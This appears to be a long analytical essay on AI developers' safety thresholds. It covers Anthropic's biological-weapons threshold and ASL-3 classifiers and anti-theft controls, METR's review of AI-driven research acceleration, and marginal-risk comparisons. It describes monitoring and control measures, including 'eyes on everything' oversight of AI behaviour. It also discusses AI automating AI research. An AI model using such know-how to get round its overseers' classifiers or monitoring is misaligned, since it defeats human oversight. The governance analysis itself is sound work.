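The reaction to Mythos Preview resembles the dispute over smoke that Yudkowsky described. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* accepted that the model was a step up, but said the restricted release seemed more like marketing than safety and complained that outsiders could hardly check the claims. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. It also found that some of these people were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version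 of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one partners received, so even careful observers can disagree about whether a model is a break when they are judging different versions of it.

OpenAI presented Astra's release as the start of the AGI era, but the main practical consequence that week was a new product for subscribers. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument that an announcement of AGI would give governments and businesses no reason to act. It is hard to think of a statement that would prompt them to act if the developer's own declaration doesn't.

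This case also supports Grace's reply, because people acted without waiting for the sceptics to agree. Anthropic gave up general sales of its model, direct competitors such as Google and Microsoft joined its programme, OpenAI delayed its largest training run, and the US government restricted access for a time. But the case was unusually favourable. Someone who finds a software flaw can demonstrate it to the company responsible, which can then repair it. Yudkowsky had in mind the risk that future AI systems escape human control, which cannot be demonstrated or repaired in this way.

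A capability threshold can partly serve as an alarm inside one company. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, so when Astra's results came in, slowing down meant following an existing policy and did not have to look like panic. The framework gave other companies no such justification, and a rival with an equally capable model could still decide that it had seen no sign of danger.

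## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold: a line that could not be placed

OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra had crossed a threshold to concluding that it had. Anthropic had much more trouble with its biological weapons threshold. In May 2025 it began treating its newest model as though the model had crossed that threshold, and nine months later it still didn't know whether the model had.

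### What counted as significant help

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the rules at the time. The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though Anthropic's tests concentrated on biology. A model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. Anthropic then had to protect the model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than its usual ASL-2.

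Anthropic's testers had to estimate how much further attackers with money and up to a year, but no expertise, would get with the model than with the online resources of 2023. This baseline is fixed. If Anthropic had compared each model with whatever was online at the time, every new model on the market would have raised the baseline for the next. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

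To reach the threshold as the main text defined it, a model had to help with making or obtaining a weapon and also with deploying it, but in the appendix any one of these was enough. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it would therefore reach the threshold only under the appendix's wording. Anthropic put no number on "significantly" and admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

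### When a full assessment was due

Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on every model. It first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A new assessment was due if either of two conditions held:

- On automated tests in the relevant fields, the model was ahead by a factor of four or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated.

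*Effective compute* is training computation adjusted for better methods. A fourfold lead means the new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation. Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar because it had no better measure of these improvements. The check also applied to existing models, since better prompts and tools can make a model more capable after its release. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because frequent testing was taking up time its teams could have spent improving the tests.

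Anthropic's rule compares each new model with the last one that was fully assessed, not with the previous release. Suppose the company fully assesses model A and then releases a new model every month, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The first three have 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times A's effective compute, so none of them needs a full assessment. The fourth has about 5.1 times as much and does. If the company compared each model only with the previous release, the factor would always be 1.5 and it would never have to run the full tests, even though its latest model would have about 130 times A's effective compute after a year. The six-month condition would not help either, because the previous release would only ever be a month old. Under the actual rule, that condition covers slower growth. If effective compute grew by a factor of 1.2 each month, the latest model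 would have only about three times A's after six months, but an assessment would still be due.

In this scheme, the fourth model replaces A as the reference point only after Anthropic has fully assessed it. That assessment compares the model with the threshold, not with an earlier model. By contrast, each damaged O-ring expanded the shuttle managers' "experience base".

If model A was just below the threshold, a model with 3.9 times its effective compute could still cross it without a full assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could order an assessment at any time, and could limit training to a smaller increase when a model was just below the threshold. An earlier version of the policy had included a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped it because the science of testing was too immature to show how large a buffer should be.

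### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

In a full assessment, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only by showing that it was unlikely to reach the threshold. Anthropic had to work out how attackers might use the model, test versions without safety training, and estimate how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If it could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.

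In May 2025, Anthropic used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it had not determined that it was.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a plan to acquire a biological weapon, relative to people with only the internet | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
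| Long virology task 1 | Below 50 per cent rules the threshold out, above 80 per cent rules it in | 55 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 63.5 per cent | 72 per cent |

For the planning test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write plans, which the consultancy Deloitte graded. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. All of them made critical errors.

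Opus 4 was below the 2.8 line, but Anthropic judged the result too close to be reassuring. This was sensible because the groups were small. If the internet group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. The trial could have cleared Opus 4, but it could not have shown that the model was over the upper line. Anthropic had set that line at five times the internet group's score or a gain of 0.8, presumably 80 percentage points. With that group at 25 per cent, even a perfect plan would score only four times as much, a gain of 75 points.

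The virology scores did not clearly separate the two models either. Sonnet 4 scored above 50 per cent on both tasks, which put it in a middle zone where more evidence was needed. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 partly because Deloitte's experts, who had questioned both models at length, found it similar to the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before.

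Opus 4 would have looked much safer if it had been compared with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had improved plans by a factor of 1.53, so Opus 4 added a further factor of about 1.65. This figure is rough because the two results come from different rounds of testing, but a rule that permitted any gain over the previous model below a factor of 2.8 would easily have allowed both gains.

### Safeguards for an unclear case

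The most visible safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material about these weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that copying out the model's very large files would take a long time. Anthropic had started work on the safeguards before it knew it would need them, and reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

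Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect the same month, also made ASL-3 easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than from a stolen copy. That is plausible, but the company revised the required safeguards just as they were about to apply.

Under the "could not rule out" rule, an unclear case counts as a crossing, as it later did when OpenAI assessed Astra. In the earlier example of ten models, where M4 to M7 were unclear, safeguards would begin at M4. Safeguards that begin too early cost some money and block some harmless questions from biologists, but these harms are small compared with a pandemic.

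The rule doesn't get rid of vagueness, because someone still has to judge when a case stops being clear, as Sonnet 4 illustrates. Where safeguards begin also depends on how good the tests are, so two equally dangerous models could get different verdicts if developers had better tests for one of them. Anthropic foresaw part of this in a footnote about a possibly long period in which it can't rule out the risk but models are not demonstrably close to the threshold.

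### A trial with 153 novices

A written plan is weak evidence about what someone could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested laboratory work directly. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no instruction beyond safety and AI training. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and blocked AI for the other 76. The models included Claude Opus 4 without its classifiers.

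Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, although that difference could be due to chance. More people in the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

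The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices like these, but it can't rule out a moderate one. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

A more precise result might not have settled the matter either. If a perfect trial found that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 5 in 100 to 7 in 100, people could still disagree about whether that is "significant" help. Better evidence can show what a model does, but somebody has to decide how much help is too much, as Anthropic had tried to do with its factors of 2.8 and 5.

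The trial's results also came late, in February 2026. By then, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five times as long as when the trial ended.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Six days after the date on that paper, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, probably the one by Hong and colleagues, and complained that more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

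Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. This didn't happen, partly because "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for anyone who isn't already worried. Anthropic does credit the policy with making the company itself develop better safeguards, and it found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
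|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, compared with 2023 resources | Similar wording, for chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, with no stated comparison |
| What leads to a new analysis | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a published discussion of any public model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report |
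| If safeguards are not ready | Restrict the model and pause training of comparable ones | No general commitment to pause |
| Safeguards for higher levels | ASL-4, with details to follow | A "strong argument" that the risk is low, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to provide alone |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still protects against gradual drift in one respect. It compares new models with those in the latest Risk Report, not with the previous release, so small steps add up, and at most six months can pass before the next report. But it no longer gives a number for "significantly more capable", and a Risk Report only obliges Anthropic to explain itself, whereas a full assessment could oblige it to hold a model back. The loss of the 2023 baseline may matter more in the long run, because a reader can no longer tell what to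 compare the help with when judging whether it is significant.

The immediate effect for biology was small. Anthropic promised to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what other companies did. Precautions it had introduced provisionally for one model became permanent.

### The incentive not to cross

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, thinks people rarely know enough about the future of AI to write good binding commitments, and that a company can end up bound to the wrong ones. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers at the higher thresholds. He did not think Anthropic could provide this in time without halting development, possibly for years, and he doubted a halt by one company would persuade anyone while the evidence was so ambiguous.

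These consequences could also distort the assessment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if crossing it means very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Even an honest assessor can respond to the pressure when the evidence is mixed, by asking for one more study or giving more weight to the tests that the model failed. The "could not rule out" rule should prevent this by counting doubt as a crossing, but the pressure then affects the judgment of whether any doubt remains.

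Anthropic's record fits this account, although two cases don't prove much. It readily admitted doubt about Opus 4, when doing so meant adding safeguards it could manage. No model had yet tested its commitment to pause when it gave that commitment up. A precautionary rule is probably most reliable when the precaution is easy to take, but the most dangerous models are likely to need the most burdensome precautions.

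### Objections to version 3

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), accepts that if Anthropic was not going to keep its commitments, it was right to say so in advance, but he still regards the change as a broken promise. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some employees had told outsiders it would bind the company, and people had decided whether to support Anthropic or work there partly on that basis. He expects the change to make later commitments harder to believe, including those between companies and governments.

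Mowshowitz examined the new rules in a follow-up post, *Dive Into The Details*. His main complaint is that Anthropic no longer has to pass any fixed test before it releases a model. It has to make a strong argument, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. He doesn't see how this could restrain a company that badly wants to release something. He also notes that new models were arriving about every two months, faster than the Risk Reports, although the discussion required for a much stronger model partly fills that gap.

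Mowshowitz reports that Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on published risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, development could halt when a model reached a certain ability. Without such tripwires, danger might rise slowly without ever prompting a response. Karnofsky's side can fairly answer that the tripwire was triggered in May 2025 and hardly anyone outside Anthropic responded. But it did make Anthropic act, and a published report is less likely to do that because the company can answer it with an explanation.

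Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research institute GovAI, disliked the update at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and later used an exception for competitors' behaviour, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option. They had thought a pause unlikely, and they value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The new policy requires outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

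### The next threshold up

Anthropic no longer tries to determine whether its leading models cross the lower threshold, which it now calls CB-1. It treats them as having the relevant abilities, as it did for Claude Opus 5 and again in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). The harder judgements now concern CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In version 3.0, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert members, make and use a weapon that might do far more damage than COVID-19.

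This higher threshold also seems to have become harder to judge as models improved. In June 2026, Anthropic judged in the system card *Claude Fable 5* that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This wording is close to that of version 3.0, but leaves open how destructive the resulting weapon could be.

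By then the wording may already have changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a site that tracks companies' terms, under version 3.3 a model crosses the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar, because a model can help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace the best of them. But Anthropic had less to gain from raising the bar than a year earlier, because under version 3.0 crossing CB-2 meant extending the existing protections to more uses and advising policymakers on the threat, not pausing.

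In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

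## Anthropic's research acceleration threshold: met without a model that meets it

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold. The two statements can both be true because one way of meeting the threshold depends on how quickly Anthropic's models improve from one to the next, which is not a property of any single model.

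### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still in force in mid-November. The threshold is about AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as weapons, robotics and energy. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research. It thinks current models are probably strongest there, and faster AI research could also bring on the other dangers sooner. The threshold is met if Anthropic determines that either of these is true:

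1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating AI research.

For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

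Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research and the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions, over at least three model generations. Using these baselines protects against missing a gradual acceleration. If the pace of progress rose by 30 per cent a year and Anthropic compared each year only with the last, it would never see a doubling, although after three years the pace would be about 2.2 times the original.

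However, the baseline now depends on what caused past progress instead of when it happened. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate. Under version 3.4, people first have to agree on which past progress owed little to AI. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident in August that its 2025 speed-up had come from other factors. If that is right and the faster pace lasted for three generations, that pace becomes the baseline, and progress must be faster still to count as a doubling. Three generations take only about half a year if every release counts as a generation and releases are two months apart.

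### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling research

Some readers of version 3.0 thought the threshold might refer to doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the progress itself, which is much harder.

In the policy's example, training computation triples in a baseline year and better methods make it three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. Progress has doubled if one year brings two years' growth, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If AI speeds up only the improvement of methods and computation still triples each year, methods have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, because 3 × 27 = 81. That would take three years at the baseline rate, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3.

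The researchers have to speed up by even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments doesn't change, tripling research output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, and gets a range of roughly 4 to 9 times. She then raises her guess to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her figure, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

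The result is sensitive to the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 in the formula and experiments 0.3, about five times the labour would be enough. With the weights reversed, it would take almost 40 times as much.

Under the same formula, doubling researchers' speed would make methods improve about 1.4 times as fast. Growth in computation supplies the other half of progress in the example, so overall progress would be only about 21 per cent faster.

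This makes it hard to judge the threshold from how much code a company writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that the increase still implied coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, a doubling of that kind would leave Anthropic well short of its threshold.

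### From weak evidence to a factor of 1.97

In February 2026, before it adopted this definition, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of the threshold. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Its risk report that month concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR found in a review that the evidence was inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model was an important part of the case, but it had few participants and coarse answer options, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's more basic objection was that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could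 greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field. A lack of such reports is a weak safeguard for the future, since they appear only after the automation has happened.

By August, Anthropic was measuring acceleration more directly. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month covered its models up to 15 July. The company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. According to SiliconANGLE, it was also less confident than before that it had not met the threshold.

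METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

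The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 per cent, and no existing measure of AI progress is nearly that precise. "Less than 2" described the estimate accurately but made an unclear case sound clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

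With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated the biological weapons threshold as crossed because it was unsure whether the model had crossed it. Version 3.4 of the policy instead says that the research threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is, so a plausible crossing no longer counts. Under the old rule, the research threshold would probably have counted as met from August, if not earlier.

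### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to a broader study between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

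The study concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but did not mention that the estimate applied only to clearly specified tasks.

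The main published evidence is Anthropic's benchmark index, which showed the jump to Claude Mythos Preview in April. Before that jump, the index had been rising by 15.7 points a year. A trend line through METR's newer data rises by about 29 points a year. The table compares estimates of the acceleration.

| Source of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
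| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

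The figures from the two system cards come from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). He points out that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. METR could also see scores for unreleased models, and these don't fit that account.

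The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. The difference matters for the threshold because a jump, unlike a steeper trend, happens only once. Anthropic attributed most of the part of the jump it could explain to human research. If dprkay's version is right, a one-off human advance accounts for part of the apparent doubling.

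METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life". The evidence for the second way of meeting the threshold is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the first.

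Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Before METR had reached a conclusion on how Anthropic divided computing power between safety and capabilities, Anthropic also dropped the planned check of it. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

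### Whether the threshold had already been crossed

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, because progress was about twice as fast as before and AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast.

Her reading is reasonable if the only baseline is the pace before AI contributed much. It is less certain if progress is compared with what its pace would be now without AI. If the old pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then the pace without AI would be about 1.18. The current pace is only about 1.6 times that, and doubling it would require nearly 2.4 times the old pace. This is a rough calculation from two uncertain numbers, but it shows that people can accept METR's findings and still disagree about whether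 the observed acceleration meets the definition.

### Evidence from other developers

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Their arrival does not show that AI was automating research, so a steeper trend alone does not satisfy Anthropic's definition.

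In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if new improvements are becoming harder to find. AI could then be doing much of the work behind recent gains while the overall pace stays the same.

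The evidence that progress has accelerated since late 2025 is therefore strongest for Anthropic. Even for Anthropic, the evidence that the pace has doubled is weaker, and the evidence that AI is the cause is weaker still, because METR's best evidence about the cause is not public.

### Three filings in fifteen days

In the documents for selling its shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner compares the versions.

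In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met. Its grounds were the pace of its progress as a whole and its expectations for later models, not its observations of current ones. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

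Relying on expectations has an advantage because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, doubling the pace would add only about 4 points to Anthropic's index in three months, less than the roughly 5 points by which Mythos Preview alone exceeded the trend. A company that waited for a clear signal could spend several months at double speed before seeing one.

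However, outsiders can't check an expectation against results that don't exist yet. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe publicly. In its filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. The declaration is good evidence of what Anthropic believes, and it would have been easier for the company to keep waiting, but it adds little that outsiders could use to test METR's estimate.

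### How a series can cross a line that no model crosses

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff and did not consider it to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card was about that one model, while the filing was about the pace of research and what Anthropic expected from later models.

The pace of progress can double without any release looking unusual. Suppose each new model scores 2.6 points higher than the last. With a release every two months, the score rises by about 16 points a year, and with a release every month, by about 31. A reviewer who compares only the scores of successive models will miss this change, because the gain per model stays the same and only the time between releases shrinks.

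This avoids one part of the sorites argument. It may be true of any two neighbouring models that if the first does not meet the threshold by itself, neither does the second. The series can still meet it, because the second route applies to the series as a whole. The point of departure is then a feature of the whole development, so nobody has to find the one model that caused it.

A rate can still be vague, because Anthropic has to decide which period to measure, which index to use and how much of the change to credit to AI. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much these choices matter. But even if people disagree about them, a stated rate can reveal a change that a developer would miss by comparing each model only with its predecessor.

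It is hard to know what to do once a series of models has crossed the threshold. OpenAI could limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities because Astra itself had them. But withholding Mythos 5.2 from customers would not slow Anthropic's research if its own staff kept using it. A safeguard against acceleration has to apply to how the company develops AI, including its use of models it never releases.

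### What the declaration required

Anthropic's plans for this threshold do mostly concern its own conduct:

- Carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.
- Record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security problems and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything".
- Assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings.
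- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for reporting them.
- Publish its progress on all of these in risk reports, subject to external review.

Some of this was already under way, including the security projects, which Anthropic had launched by April. None of the plans requires the company to pause or slow its research.

The policy also sets a more demanding standard for the whole industry at this point, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. Developers should make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by leading states nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one.

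The rule on external review is written for individual models. A heavily redacted risk report needs a full outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that it concludes crosses the research threshold. After 10 November, Anthropic had met the threshold but had not said that any model crossed it, so the requirement, read literally, did not apply. Anthropic probably did not intend this, since its plans for the threshold include external review and METR had already reviewed parts of two risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. Still, if a company sets a threshold for a series of models, it needs to write the resulting obligations to cover the series.

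Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would publish more. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. OpenAI had announced its concerns about Astra in a public post, but someone tracking Anthropic's safety policy would have had to read the second amendment to a share prospectus to learn that the company had met this threshold.

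## Marginal risk: judging each model against those already released

Anthropic's research threshold compares the company's progress with its own past. Developers also compare their models with what other companies have released, and some include this comparison in their safety policies. A model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. Its *absolute risk* is the total risk it poses with its safeguards in place, whatever else is available. A model that is good at hacking can have a high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk if a rival already sells one that is just as good.

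### Fixed and moving comparisons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts marginal assessment with static historical standards, which a developer sets at one point, such as 2023, and never adjusts. Static standards are clear and consistent, but they can hold back a developer whose rivals are less strict, and they ignore changes in threats, including those unrelated to AI. Marginal assessment takes these changes into account but allows *risk creep*, in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold while the total keeps growing. One careless developer can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

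Several companies compare each new model with a baseline that changes as other models are released. According to the Forum, Microsoft compares a model with the tools and information available now, including models that anyone can download. Meta looks for "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve with existing resources, including other leading models. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out, Meta promises to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Read literally, the promise covers neither of two equally dangerous models, since neither is unique.

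OpenAI also uses the phrase "net new", but suggests comparing with the tools available in 2021, before today's AI models. A danger can count as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons also uses the 2021 comparison, as does the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements. Under this threshold, a model's help counts just as much even if a novice could now get the same help from several rival chatbots.

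### Ten small increases

The following figures are only an illustration, since nobody can measure the total risk from AI this precisely. Suppose a rule forbids any release that raises total risk by more than 10 per cent, and ten developers in turn each release a model that raises it by 5 per cent. If total risk starts at 100, it is 105 after the first release and 110.25 after the second. After the tenth it is

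100 × 1.05^10 ≈ 163.

Every release passes, but together they raise total risk by 63 per cent. A single release that raised it that much would have failed. If each developer had raised risk by the full 10 per cent allowed, the total would have reached 259.

Now suppose the 10 per cent limit applies to the starting level, so total risk may never exceed 110. The first model passes, but the second fails because it would raise the total to 110.25. Its developer could still release it with safeguards that kept the increase to about 4.7 per cent. Later models could then add almost no risk until something reduced the total, such as better safeguards on older models or better defences against attacks.

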